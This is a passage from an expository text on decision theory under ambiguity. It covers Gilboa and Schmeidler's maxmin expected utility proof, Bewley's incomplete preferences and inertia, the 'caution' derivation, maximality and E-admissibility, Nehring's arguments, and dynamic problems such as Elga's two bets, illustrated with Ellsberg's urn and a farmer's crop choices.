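The proof starts with constant acts. Certainty independence is the same as full independence for these, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides the utility function u. Monotonicity and continuity imply that every act f is exactly as good as some lottery that the agent gets in every state. The utility of that lottery is the value of f. This value depends only on the list a of utilities that f yields in the states, so we can write it as I(a).

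Certainty independence implies that multiplying all of an act's utilities by a positive number multiplies its value by that number, and that adding c to its utility in every state adds c to its value. Suppose an act f with utilities a is exactly as good as a certain lottery y. If the agent mixes both half and half with a lottery worth 0, they remain equally good, so I(a/2) = I(a)/2, and likewise for other positive multiples. If she instead mixes both with a lottery worth c, then I(a/2 + c/2) = I(a)/2 + c/2. Doubling the utilities gives I(a + c) = I(a) + c.

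Uncertainty aversion makes I concave, which means that the value of an equal mixture of two acts a and b is never below the average of I(a) and I(b). If the acts have the same value, this is just the axiom. If I(a) is higher than I(b) by d, adding d to b in every state gives the two acts the same value, so their equal mixture is worth at least I(a). Removing this bonus lowers the mixture's value by d/2, to at least I(a) − d/2, which is the average of I(a) and I(b).

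A concave surface has a flat plane that touches it at any given point and is nowhere below it. Take the plane that touches the graph of I at a list b. Because I scales, this plane passes through the origin, so its height at any list is a weighted sum of the utilities in the list. None of the weights is negative, because by monotonicity I never falls when a utility rises. The weights add up to 1, because otherwise a large enough bonus or penalty in every state would lift I above the plane. The weights are therefore a probability distribution p, and

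EU_p(b) = I(b), while EU_p(a) ≥ I(a) for every other list a.

Let C be the smallest closed convex set containing the distributions obtained this way from all the lists. For each act, no distribution in C gives an expected utility below the act's value, and at least one gives exactly that value. The value of each act is therefore its lowest expected utility over C.

Ellsberg's urn illustrates this. An act that yields r, b and y on red, black and yellow has the value r/3 + (2/3) × min(b, y). The graph of this function has two flat faces that meet in a ridge where b = y. The slopes of one face are the colour probabilities for an urn without yellow balls, and the slopes of the other are those for an urn without black balls. The planes that touch the graph only along the ridge correspond to the compositions in between.

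Conversely, the formula implies uncertainty aversion because it applies the same distribution to both parts of a mixture. The worst case for a bet on black is an urn without black balls, and the worst case for a bet on yellow is an urn without yellow balls. No urn lacks both, so the mixture's worst case is better than the average of the two separate worst cases.

The set C is unique. If two different sets represented the same preferences, one would contain a distribution p outside the other. A hyperplane would separate p from the other set, and it corresponds to an act whose expected utility under p is below its minimum over that set. The two sets would therefore give this act different values. But the act is exactly as good as some certain lottery, which has the same value under every set, so both sets would have to give the act that value.

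With two states, an observer can work out the set from two bets. If the farmer regards a prize of utility 1 in a wet season as equal to a certain utility of 0.4, and the same prize in a dry season as equal to 0.3, then her probabilities for a wet season range from 0.4 to 0.7. With more states, bets on events are not enough to identify the set. Suppose one agent's set consists of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and everything between them, while another's contains every distribution that keeps each state's probability within the same limits. The two agents value every bet on an event alike, but an act with utilities (1, 2, 0) is worth 1.1 to the first and 1 to the second.

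If the agent satisfies full independence, C shrinks to a single distribution. Consider an act with utilities a and another with utilities −a. Their equal mixture yields 0 in every state, so it is worth 0. Under full independence, the value of an equal mixture is the average of the two acts' values, so I(−a) = −I(a). But I(−a) is the lowest expected utility of −a, which is minus the highest expected utility of a. The lowest and highest expected utilities of every act must therefore be equal, so C has only one member. In Ellsberg's urn, the lowest expected utility of the bet on black is 0 and the highest is 2/3, so independence fails.

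### Whether a hedge is worth paying for

The theorem passes two of the tests for a justification, because the axioms hold exactly when the agent follows the rule, and because her preferences determine the set of priors. Whether she has reason to accept the axioms depends mostly on the axiom of uncertainty aversion.

The case for uncertainty aversion is that hedging limits the damage from a wrong model. *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors* (Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, 2000) describes an uncertain agent as someone who isn't sure which weights to use in evaluating acts, and who worries that the true weights will be unfavourable to whatever she chooses. If different weights are unfavourable to different acts, combining the acts reduces that risk. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow can each have an expected utility anywhere from 0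 to 2/3. An equal mixture of the two has an expected utility of 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so a mistake about the composition does her no harm.

A Bayesian who considers black and yellow equally likely values all three options at 1/3, so she doesn't object to the hedge but sees no reason to give up any utility for it. A maxmin agent whose set contains every composition would give up almost a third of the prize's utility to exchange the bet on black for the mixture. The Bayesian can also allow for mistakes in her model by spreading her prior over several compositions. The hedge then narrows the range of expected utilities across compositions, but her utilities already include her dislike of risk, and she doesn't see why she should count it again. The maxmin agent has to answer that not knowing the odds is a separate reason for caution.

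In 1961 the statistician Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg with an example that makes this answer harder to give. Before anyone draws a ball, a fair coin decides which bet the player gets:

| Package | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | Black or yellow |
| B | Black | Red or yellow |

A player who makes the usual choices prefers her bet in package A whichever way the coin lands. Yet both packages pay $100 with probability 1/2, whatever the colour of the ball.

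A maxmin agent can argue that the bets in package B hedge each other, since "black" is worst when there are no black balls and "red or yellow" is worst when there are no yellow ones. Separately the bets are worth 0 and 1/3, but the package is worth 1/2, the same as package A. Yet once the coin has landed, she would pay to exchange her bet from package B for the corresponding bet in package A, although she has learned nothing about the urn. She can avoid this reversal by valuing a package at the average value of its two bets whenever the coin is tossed before the draw. But she then values package A at 1/2 and package B at 1/6, so she strictly prefers one of two packages that offer the same chances. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's own mixtures, the coin is tossed after the draw, when there is nothing left to exchange. Their axiom therefore avoids the reversal, though it may still arise for an agent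 who must choose in stages.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that anyone who counts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call irrational, such as letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision or avoiding information. Even if hedges are valuable in a single decision, a defender of uncertainty aversion still has to explain what the agent should do when she can reconsider.

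### What the set represents

Gilboa and Schmeidler motivate the rule by saying that someone with too little information to form a prior considers a set C of priors possible. They also suggest that C could be the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, in which case their axioms would yield Wald's minimax rule.

But the axioms don't require the set of priors to fit the agent's information. A player who has counted the 30 red balls can satisfy all six axioms with a set of priors that all give red probability zero. So can a player whose only prior makes all the other 60 balls yellow. Savage's theorem doesn't require a sensible prior either, but the limitation matters more here because the case for using a set was that the agent should not go beyond her evidence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that what this literature calls beliefs has little to do with beliefs in the usual sense.

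Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, add the information to the theory. Their agent ranks pairs (P, f), where f is an act and P is a set of distributions that she is told contains the true one. She can therefore compare a bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls with the same kind of bet on an urn of unknown composition. They keep close relatives of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for each fixed P, and assume that a lottery which doesn't depend on the state is equally good whatever the information. The agent then values a pair by

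V(P, f) = min over p in φ(P) of EU_p(f),

where φ(P) is the set that she actually uses when she is told P.

Two further axioms keep φ(P) inside P. The first requires an agent who is told a single distribution to value an act by the lottery it induces under that distribution. The second requires that if she ranks f at least as high as g under each distribution in P, she also does so when she knows only P. Together they exclude the player who treats red as impossible after counting the red balls. They still allow φ(P) to be any closed convex subset of P, from a single distribution to the whole set, so the agent need not consider every distribution her evidence allows.

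Gajdos and colleagues use this freedom to separate caution from information. One agent is more averse to imprecision than another if she prefers a bet with known odds to the same bet with unknown odds whenever the other does. Under one more axiom, about how mixtures relate to information, this holds exactly when her selected set contains the other's for every P. The comparison works even if the two agents differ in their attitudes to risk. The farmer's range of probabilities for a wet season could be wider than her neighbour's because she knows less or because she is more cautious, but if both have seen the same forecast, only caution can explain the difference.

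With further axioms, Gajdos and colleagues derive a particular form for the selected set. The agent shrinks P towards its centre s(P), which they define by a geometric construction, the Steiner point. Her valuation is then

V(P, f) = ε × (the minimum of EU_p(f) over P) + (1 − ε) × EU_s(P)(f),

where ε, a number between 0 and 1, measures her aversion to imprecision. At ε = 1 she uses the whole of P, and at ε = 0 she is a Bayesian. The centre for Ellsberg's urn gives each colour 1/3, so the bet on black is worth (1 − ε)/3 and the bet on red or yellow is worth (2 − ε)/3. The other two bets are still worth 1/3 and 2/3. The player therefore makes the usual choices for every ε above 0. Ellsberg himself had proposed a rule of this form. He thought that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without actually expecting the worst. The urn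 is evidence of some caution, but it doesn't show that anyone takes the worst case over every composition.

The milder rule also brings back a problem with Laplace's rule. If an urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportion, a bet on black is worth (1 − ε)/2. If it contains balls of four colours in unknown proportion, a bet on one colour is worth (1 − ε)/4. The two bets have equal value only at ε = 1, when both are worth nothing. An agent who uses a centre has to choose which list of colours to start from.

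Gajdos and colleagues also offer an argument for uncertainty aversion based on a preference for information. One of their examples is essentially a bet in which a fair coin selects one of two urns, each with black and white balls in unknown proportion, and the agent wins on black from the left urn or white from the right. Her chance of winning may be anything from 0 to 1. If she is told that the urns have the same composition, the chance is exactly 1/2, because each extra black ball helps on the left as much as it hurts on the right. Her bet is then equivalent to letting a coin decide whether she bets on black or white in a single urn, which is a hedge. They prove that, given some more technical axioms, an agent who never prefers less precise information of this kind must satisfy uncertainty aversion.

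They define "more precise" narrowly, because people don't always prefer a smaller set. Someone who has bet on black would rather remain uncertain than learn that there are no black balls. The condition on information is easier to accept than the condition on mixtures, but it doesn't require a wide set either. A Bayesian who thinks each colour equally likely gives the bet a probability of 1/2 with or without the extra information, so she satisfies the condition without valuing hedges.

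### The theorem without lotteries

Gilboa and Schmeidler's mixtures use lotteries with known odds, which is awkward in a theory for agents who lack probabilities. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues derive the same rule for Savage's acts, which assign each state an outcome rather than a lottery. The outcomes are numbers in an interval, such as sums of money, and the agent prefers more to less.

Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues do without lotteries, so they use the agent's trade-offs on a single event A to define when one outcome is halfway between two others in utility. Their other axioms ensure that she ranks acts that pay less on A than off it as though A had a fixed probability. Suppose that raising the payment off A from $4 to $9 would exactly compensate her for receiving $1 instead of $4 on A, and that raising it from $9 to $16 would too. The two increases are then equal in utility, so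 $9 is halfway between $4 and $16. An act that pays $9 in some state is therefore, in utility terms, an equal mixture of acts that pay $4 and $16 there. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues restate certainty independence and uncertainty aversion using mixtures defined this way, and again obtain a unique credal set.

The construction requires an event on which the agent will make trade-offs. Under maximin over outcomes there is none, because no gain in other states makes up for a loss in the worst one, so her choices cannot show how far apart two outcomes are in utility. This version of the theorem therefore requires an event whose highest probability over the agent's set of distributions is above 0 and below 1. The set of all distributions has no such event, so this version covers an agent who can rule out some distributions, but not Milnor's completely ignorant agent. Gilboa and Schmeidler's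 version covers both, because it uses lotteries to measure utility independently of the states.

### Without uncertainty aversion

Some people make the opposite choices in Ellsberg's urn, preferring "black" to "red" and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". No credal set that gives red a probability of 1/3 fits these choices under maxmin expected utility. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2019), in *Boolean Representations of Preferences under Ambiguity*, drop uncertainty aversion, keep the other axioms and prove that the agent then ranks acts by

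W(f) = max over P in 𝒫 of (min over p in P of EU_p(f)),

where 𝒫 is a collection of credal sets instead of one. The agent finds the lowest expected utility of an act in each set and values the act by the highest of these. If the collection has only one set, this is maxmin expected utility. If every set contains a single distribution, the agent takes the best case instead of the worst.

Suppose the player's collection has two sets, one of urns with at most 20 black balls and one of urns with at least 40. She values a bet on black at 40/90, using the second set, and a bet on red at 30/90. She values "red or yellow" at 70/90, using the first set, and "black or yellow" at 60/90. She therefore chooses black over red and "red or yellow" over "black or yellow". These choices are less common than the usual ones, but they also satisfy weak order, monotonicity, continuity and certainty independence.

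An agent can even be cautious in a fairly strong sense without following maxmin expected utility. Frick and colleagues show that if all the sets in the collection share a distribution, she likes every complete hedge, meaning a mixture of equally good acts that removes all the uncertainty. She may still dislike a partial hedge. Suppose there are three states, and she values an act at the lower of two numbers, its average utility over the three states and the higher of its utilities in the first two. This rule fits the formula, with two sets that both contain the uniform distribution. She values (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) at 1 each, but their equal mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 3), at only 0.5.

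The minimum in Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula therefore depends on the agent welcoming every hedge, including those that leave some uncertainty. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues consider this reasonable, because a partial hedge may still reduce the agent's exposure to unfavourable weights. But welcoming every hedge is a stronger requirement than Ellsberg's urn supports, and someone who doubts it can accept all the other axioms and reject maximin. Later theorems start from an agent who cannot rank every pair of acts, and derive the minimum from an assumption about caution instead.

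## From incomplete preferences to maximin through caution, 1986 to 2010

If an agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions, one act will often be better than another under some of the distributions and worse under others. Milnor's axioms, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's, require her to rank the acts anyway. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002), first circulated in 1986, lets her leave them unranked, and can therefore keep the full independence axiom, which maximin violates. In 2010, four economists derived maximin from a version of Bewley's rule and a principle of caution.

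### Preferring only what every distribution favours

Bewley starts from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms and drops the requirement that the agent rank every pair of acts. She still has to rank the outcomes themselves, so any gaps in her preferences come from her uncertainty about the state. He proves that there is then a closed convex set C of distributions such that

f ≻ g exactly when EU_p(f) > EU_p(g) for every p in C.

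In the proof, independence ensures that a preference for f over g depends only on the differences between their utilities in each state. A list of differences is an improvement if the agent would welcome it. Mixtures and positive multiples of improvements are also improvements, as is any list of gains in every state, but the list of zeros is not. The improvements are therefore the points that lie on the positive side of every hyperplane in some family of hyperplanes through zero. The normal to each hyperplane, scaled so that its entries add up to 1, is one of the distributions in C. If the agent's preferences were complete, C would contain only one distribution.

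The farmer who puts the probability of a wet season between 0.4 and 0.7 prefers beans to sorghum, because beans have an expected utility between 4.4 and 6.2, while sorghum yields 4 in any season. But she has no preference between beans and maize, since maize is worse at 0.4 (4 against 4.4) and better at 0.7 (7 against 6.2). She isn't indifferent between them, because then a bonus of 0.1 for sowing maize would make her prefer it. Even with the bonus, maize is worse at 0.4, so she still has no preference.

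Bewley does not think such gaps make her irrational. He defines a rational person as someone who does the best she can, with reason and the available information, to further her own interests and values. Where she has no preference, she has no goal that her choice could fail to serve. He defends the usual axioms for known probabilities because averages come close to actual results when someone plays a lottery many times. When the probabilities are unknown, he sees no argument for completeness.

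Bewley's rule would also explain why people who disagree rarely bet. Two Bayesians with different probabilities for rain can find odds that both consider favourable. Under Bewley's rule, two people bet only if one person's lowest probability for rain is above the other's highest.

The rule leaves many choices open, including both of those in Ellsberg's urn, because which bet is better depends on the urn's composition. Bewley concedes that Ellsberg's experiments neither confirm nor contradict his theory, and that maxmin expected utility has the advantage here.

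### Inertia

Bewley adds an assumption he calls inertia. The agent leaves her status quo only for an alternative that is better on every distribution in her set. If the farmer has planned to sow maize and the merchant unexpectedly offers her beans, she sticks with maize, just as she would have stuck with beans if she had planned to sow them.

Critics of incomplete preferences object that an agent who chooses haphazardly between incomparable options could trade her way into a sure loss. Inertia prevents this, because she swaps only when doing so raises her expected utility under every distribution. Inertia also lets her decline bets from a better-informed opponent, such as the predictor Omega in a later argument.

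Inertia can leave her badly insured, though. Suppose the farmer has sown maize, worth 10 in a wet season and 0 in a dry one, and someone offers her a contract that pays one unit of utility in a dry season. The probability of a dry season is between 0.3 and 0.6. Under inertia, she buys the contract only if it costs less than 0.3. Under maxmin expected utility, she evaluates her crop and the contract together at the worst distribution, which gives a dry season probability 0.6, so she would pay up to 0.6. Bewley uses the reluctance to buy under inertia to explain why many insurance markets don't exist. His explanation may be right, but this reluctance counts against inertia as a rule for a cautious person, since the contract pays out when her crop is worth nothing.

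Bewley himself says that inertia is not a consequence of rationality, only consistent with it. It is also hard to say what the status quo is for someone who plans her whole life in advance. He offers three answers:

- The status quo is whatever she had planned before an option appeared that she had given probability zero.
- She expects new options but uses one only if ignoring it would leave her with a dominated plan. Bewley proves that an undominated plan of this kind exists if the new options are, in a certain sense, independent of the rest of her life.
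- She can't plan for everything, so she keeps to rough plans until she sees a clear improvement.

The last is the most realistic, but Bewley shows that it can lead to worse choices. In his example, someone borrows against an uncertain future income and ignores a small chance that insurance will become available. However small the chance, she would have done better under every distribution by borrowing slightly more and planning to insure if she could. Her status quo resulted from an oversight, but inertia gives her a reason to keep it.

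### Defensible preferences and necessary choices

The farmer has to sow something, even if she cannot justify her choice to anyone else. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) therefore gives the agent two preference relations. The first, f ≽* g, holds if she can convince others that f is at least as good as g. The paper calls such a preference objectively rational. The second, f ≽ g, holds if she would choose f over g when she has to choose. Her choice is subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong.

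"Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model" (2010) assumes that a decision maker's defensible preferences satisfy full independence but may be incomplete. These preferences then follow a weak version of Bewley's rule, in which f ≽* g exactly when EU_p(f) ≥ EU_p(g) for every p in her set of priors C. Her choices must be complete but need not satisfy independence. Suppose she knows nothing about two states and calls the acts (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good only because she has to answer. An adviser can't use that answer to prove that an equal mixture of the two acts, which removes the uncertainty, is no better than (1, 0).

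Two principles connect the relations:

- Consistency: if f ≽* g, then f ≽ g. She follows any preference that she can defend.
- Caution: if c is a sure outcome and f ≽* c does not hold, then c ≽ f. She takes the sure outcome unless she can defend the claim that the act is at least as good.

Maize has an expected utility of 4 under the distribution at one end of the farmer's range and 7 under the distribution at the other. If someone offers her a sure 3.9 instead, maize is better under both, so by consistency she sows maize. If the offer is 4.1, maize is worse under one of them, so by caution she takes the offer. She would also take any higher offer. Maize is therefore worth exactly 4 to her, its lowest expected utility.

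The general derivation is almost as short. It uses a slightly stronger form of caution, under which she strictly prefers the sure outcome.

1. A sure outcome has the same utility under every distribution. So f ≽* c exactly when the utility of c is no higher than the lowest expected utility of f over C.
2. By consistency, she chooses f over any sure outcome with a utility up to that minimum.
3. By caution, she prefers any sure outcome with a higher utility to f.
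4. By continuity, f is exactly as good as the sure outcome whose utility equals the minimum. Without continuity she could rank f just above it, as someone might who uses maximin and then breaks ties.
5. By transitivity, she ranks all acts as she ranks their equivalent sure outcomes, so she ranks them by their lowest expected utility.

The converse is easy to check, so the principles hold if and only if she follows maxmin expected utility with the same set C that represents her defensible preferences. Beyond the principles, her choices only have to be complete, transitive and continuous. Certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, which Gilboa and Schmeidler had to assume in 1989, follow from the other assumptions.

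An observer can also recover the farmer's defensible preferences from her choices, because they are the ones that survive when she mixes both acts with any third act, in any proportion. She chooses beans over maize because their minimum expected value is 4.4, against 4 for maize. If each is mixed equally with an act worth 0 in a wet season and 20 in a dry one, maize becomes (5, 10) and beans (4, 11). Both now have their lowest expected value when the probability of a wet season is 0.7, and maize is ahead by 6.5 to 6.1. Her preference has reversed, so she had to choose beans without being able to prove the choice right.

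### What caution contributes

This is probably the best case for maximin in the style of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Most of the theorem concerns preferences for which independence is plausible, and the set C has a clearer meaning than in 1989, since it represents what the agent can and cannot defend. A sceptic also has to judge only whether the agent should choose a sure outcome whenever the evidence is inconclusive, not whether every partial hedge is worth having.

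But nearly the whole dispute is about how to answer that question. Given the unanimity rule, consistency implies that an act is worth at least its lowest expected utility, and caution implies that it is worth no more. If we replace caution with the opposite principle, she takes the uncertain act unless she can defend the sure outcome as at least as good. She can defend a sure outcome as at least as good as maize only if its utility is 7 or more, so maize is now worth 7. The same derivation then leads to Γ-maximax, the optimistic rule in Troffaes's comparison.

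| Crop | Expected utility at 0.4 | Expected utility at 0.7 | Value under caution | Value under the opposite principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Beans | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Sorghum | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Consistency alone permits either rule and many between them. The farmer can pick one distribution from her set and maximise expected utility, or she can apply maximin to a smaller set, as Gajdos and colleagues propose.

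Gilboa and colleagues admit that caution is much more demanding than consistency. A longer working paper, also titled *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009), describes an act that yields 1 in every state but one, where it loses a tiny amount. If the agent knows nothing about the states, caution requires her to prefer a sure 0. By Gilboa and colleagues' own standard, she should be embarrassed to reverse this choice, and it is hard to see why she would be.

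The working paper also compares an incomplete relation with criminal law, where a court that cannot establish guilt must acquit. Caution similarly favors the sure outcome unless the uncertain option is established to be at least as good. A court has a reason for its default, since most people think it worse to punish an innocent person than to free a guilty one. The farmer would need a similar reason to think that wrongly sowing maize is worse than wrongly refusing to. She may have one if a bad harvest would ruin her, but her utilities should already include that.

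Gilboa and colleagues offer a way to soften the rule. The agent partly decides what counts as hard evidence, like the significance level in a statistical test, so she can make C smaller by accepting weaker evidence. This does not help where she has no evidence at all, as with Soares's boxes.

### Why sure outcomes are the default

Caution cannot apply to every pair of acts. If the farmer chose each act over any other that was not defensibly at least as good, she would have to choose maize over beans and beans over maize. She would be indifferent between maize and a sure 5, and between maize and a sure 6, and therefore between 5 and 6. The problem does not arise among sure outcomes, because she can rank them all under any distribution.

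Other acts also have this property. Suppose she has already planned to sow maize, and her default acts are maize plus or minus a fixed amount in both seasons. She can rank all of these too, and the derivation works as before, except that the value of an act is now its lowest expected advantage over maize. For beans this is −0.8, at a probability of 0.7, so she keeps to maize. When caution favours the status quo rather than sure outcomes, it leads to something close to Bewley's inertia instead of maximin.

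Her defensible preferences cannot settle which kind of caution is right. They satisfy full independence, so they do not change when the same act is added to both sides of a comparison. The argument for sure outcomes has to be that they are safe whichever distribution is correct. This safety is a real difference, but it depends on what else she owns. A fixed payment does not give a sure total to someone whose other income depends on the weather.

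### Maximality and E-admissibility

An agent can also accept the unanimity rule and leave its preferences incomplete. Maximality permits an option unless another is better under every distribution in the set. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* tentatively credits maximality to the economist Amartya Sen in 1970. Bewley's theory without inertia reduces to the same rule. E-admissibility is stricter, because it permits only options that are best under at least one distribution in the set.

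Suppose the farmer can sow maize worth (10, 0), millet worth (0, 9), or lentils worth (4.4, 4.4). Lentils are better than maize when the first state has probability 0.4, and better than millet when it has probability 0.7, so neither crop alone rules them out. But at every probability, at least one of the two is better than lentils.

| Rule | Crops it permits |
|---|---|
| Maximality | Maize, millet, lentils |
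| E-admissibility | Maize, millet |
| Γ-maximin | Lentils |
| Γ-maximax | Maize |

An adviser who favours E-admissibility can tell the farmer that lentils are a mistake whatever the right probability is, but can't say which crop would have been better. The farmer can reply that she wants lentils for exactly that reason. Her reply fails if she is allowed to toss a coin between maize and millet, because the toss has expected utilities of 5 and 4.5 in the two seasons, which is better than lentils in both. An agent who can randomise freely always has a maximin choice that is E-admissible, by the hyperplane argument used for Wald's theorem.

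In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note that maximality, E-admissibility and Γ-maximin all reject an option if another has a higher expected utility under every distribution. Maximality and E-admissibility need no principle of caution because they leave the final choice open. Someone could use maximin only to choose among the options that remain. If the farmer applies it to the two E-admissible crops, she sows maize, whose minimum is 4, compared with 2.7 for millet.

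### Nehring's choice between independence and consistency

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, thinks that rationality constrains choices between incomparable options more than this, but that accepting the further constraints means giving up some settled views of what a rational choice looks like. His main example is a version of Pascal's wager. If God exists, a religious life is worth 9 and a secular life −10. If not, a religious life is worth −1 and a secular life 0. The religious life has the higher expected utility if the probability of God is above 5%, so someone who considers any probability from 0 to 10% reasonable has no defensible preference. She might still choose the religious life because more is at stake if God exists.

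Now suppose there are 25 faiths, each with its own jealous god. A believer gets 9 if her god exists, −11 if another does and −1 if none does, while a secular life is still worth −10 if any god exists and 0 otherwise. She is completely ignorant about which god exists, if any, so she has no reason to favour one faith. Nehring argues that if one faith were a good choice, they all would be, and so would picking one at random. But a random faith yields −11 + 20/25 = −10.2 on average if some god exists and −1 if none does. A secular life is better in both cases, so she should choose it. The argument works only if the rival faiths are available, so it gives her no reason to reject a religion that is the only one the state permits.

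A second example makes the conflict exact. There are three states, the agent is completely ignorant, and she may randomise.

| Menu | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 0), (3, −2, −2), (−2, 3, −2), (−2, −2, 3) | (0, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 0), (−3, 2, 2), (2, −3, −3) | (0, 0, 0) |
| C | (3, −2, −2), (0, 0, 0), (5, −5, −5) | (3, −2, −2) |

In menu A, the three risky options are mirror images of each other, and picking one at random yields an average of −1/3 in every state, so she chooses (0, 0, 0). In menu B, she can treat the last two states as one, because no option distinguishes them. The risky options are then mirror images too, and a coin toss between them yields an average of −1/2, so she again chooses (0, 0, 0). Menu C is menu B with (3, −2, −2) added to every option. She gets this addition whatever she chooses, so by independence she should make the corresponding choice, (3,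 −2, −2). But menus A and C both offer (0, 0, 0) and (3, −2, −2), and she chooses the first from menu A and the second from menu C.

She has to give up either independence or choice consistency, the requirement that options she doesn't choose make no difference to her choice. Nehring gives up choice consistency, arguing that it applies to judgements about which act is best, and that an agent whose distributions disagree can make no more such judgements. She can still ask which choice has the most even support from her distributions, but the answer depends on the alternatives. A maximin agent chooses (0, 0, 0) from all three menus and gives up independence instead.

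Nehring proves that this second response leads to maximin in much the same way as Milnor's axioms do. He keeps choice consistency and symmetry, and also requires that the agent welcome mixtures and that her choice not depend on how finely she describes the states. Together with a weak form of admissibility and continuity, these conditions imply maxmin expected utility over exactly her set of reasonable distributions. Nehring derives the full pessimism without an axiom like caution, which he says assumes it openly. He still regards maximin as only a "semi-rational response" to ambiguity, because the choice often depends on one extreme distribution alone.

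Nehring's own alternative scores each option, under each extreme distribution, by how far it gets from the worst admissible result to the best, and then chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. Maize and beans each score 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other, so a farmer following the rule tosses a fair coin. Nehring suspects that the rule is too simple, and it is odd as advice, since it ignores how much is at stake under each distribution. The argument from the rival gods is more persuasive than the rule, but it relies on symmetry, so someone with any reason to favour one god over the others can resist it.

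Nehring also describes preferences between unanimity and maximin, which allow for less caution than the 2010 theorem requires. With a parameter γ between 0 and 1, the agent ranks f at least as high as g when

γ × (min EU_p(f) − min EU_p(g)) + (1 − γ) × min (EU_p(f) − EU_p(g)) ≥ 0,

where each minimum is over the distributions in her set. At γ = 0 this is the unanimity rule, and at γ = 1 it is maxmin expected utility. At γ = 1/2, the farmer prefers maize to a sure outcome below 4, prefers a sure outcome above 5.5 to maize, and leaves anything between undecided. The usual choices in Ellsberg's urn require only that γ be above 1/2.

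## Learning and sequences of choices, 1993 to 2025

The theorems so far concern a single choice. Most agents choose repeatedly and learn things between choices. A maximin agent can then stop preferring what she preferred before, even though her tastes are the same and everything she has learned is true.

### Elga's two bets

The simplest case involves no learning. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga described two bets on the same event. The first loses 10 if the event occurs and wins 15 if it doesn't. The second wins 15 if the event occurs and loses 10 if it doesn't. The agent knows in advance that she will be offered both bets, one after the other, and that she will learn nothing about the event in between. If she takes both, she gains 5 whatever happens.

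Suppose her probabilities for the event range from 0.1 to 0.8. At probability p the first bet has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which falls to −5 at 0.8. The second has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is −7.5 at 0.1. If she applies maxmin expected utility to each bet separately, she refuses both and forgoes the sure 5 they would pay together. A Bayesian never refuses both, because she takes the first bet if her probability is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions.

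Elga concluded that a rational agent has a single probability for each event. He admitted that he had no further argument against someone who refuses both bets and asked readers to imagine such a person vividly.

Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that these calculations leave out the other bet. An agent who knows that a second offer is coming should predict her response to it. If she has taken the first bet, adding the second gives her a sure 5, while keeping only the first could be worth as little as −5, so she will add the second. If she has refused the first bet, the second could be worth as little as −7.5, so she will refuse that too and end with 0. Her first choice is therefore between 5 and 0, so she takes the first bet.

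Chandler proves that a maximin agent takes at least one of the bets whatever her range of probabilities. The proof assumes that she expects to choose rationally later, knows her own beliefs, expects them to stay the same, and will remember what she did. The more permissive rules don't guarantee this. Suppose an agent's set of distributions includes one on which the event is certain, and she thinks she is as likely to take the second bet as to refuse it. On that distribution, refusing the first bet is worth 7.5 and taking it is worth −2.5. E-admissibility therefore lets her refuse the first bet, and if another distribution in her set makes the event impossible, it lets her refuse the second one too.

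She could also choose a plan for the whole sequence at the start. The lowest expected values are 5 for taking both bets, −5 for the first alone, −7.5 for the second alone and 0 for neither, so she plans to take both. Under maximin, planning and looking ahead agree whenever she learns nothing between her choices, because she ranks the possible totals the same way at every stage. At her last choice she picks the best total still available, and knowing this, she makes the earlier choices that lead to the best one overall. This argument needs a complete ranking of the totals, which maximin provides and E-admissibility does not.

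Both replies work only if she knows in advance which choices are coming, as with the two menus that implied different least favourable priors. A Bayesian does not need to know this. But in Elga's case she knows every choice in advance, so the case is not a counterexample to maximin.

### A reversal on Ellsberg's urn

Looking ahead helps less when the agent learns something. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Before the draw, a maximin agent prefers the bet on "black or yellow" to the bet on "red or yellow". Someone then draws a ball and tells her only that it isn't yellow.

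The standard way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. If the urn has n black balls, the probability of red given that the ball isn't yellow is 30/(30 + n), and the probability of black is n/(30 + n). As n goes from 0 to 60, the probability of red falls from 1 to 1/3 and the probability of black rises from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet | Lowest expected utility before the draw | Lowest expected utility after "not yellow" |
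|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Her preference has reversed. If she had heard that the ball was yellow, both bets would have won and she would have been indifferent. So she starts out preferring "black or yellow", although she can work out that she won't prefer it after either message. The yellow part of the bet hedged against an urn with few black balls, and it no longer does so once she knows the ball isn't yellow.

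This can leave her worse off. Suppose she holds the bet on "red or yellow" and doesn't look ahead. She will give up 0.3 of the prize's utility to exchange it for "black or yellow", since 2/3 − 0.3 is more than 1/3. If she then hears that the ball isn't yellow, she will give up another 0.3 to change back, since 1/3 − 0.3 is more than 0. She has then given up 0.6 and holds the bet she started with. If the ball is yellow, she has given up 0.3 to exchange one winning bet for another. In both cases, she would have done better to keep her original bet.

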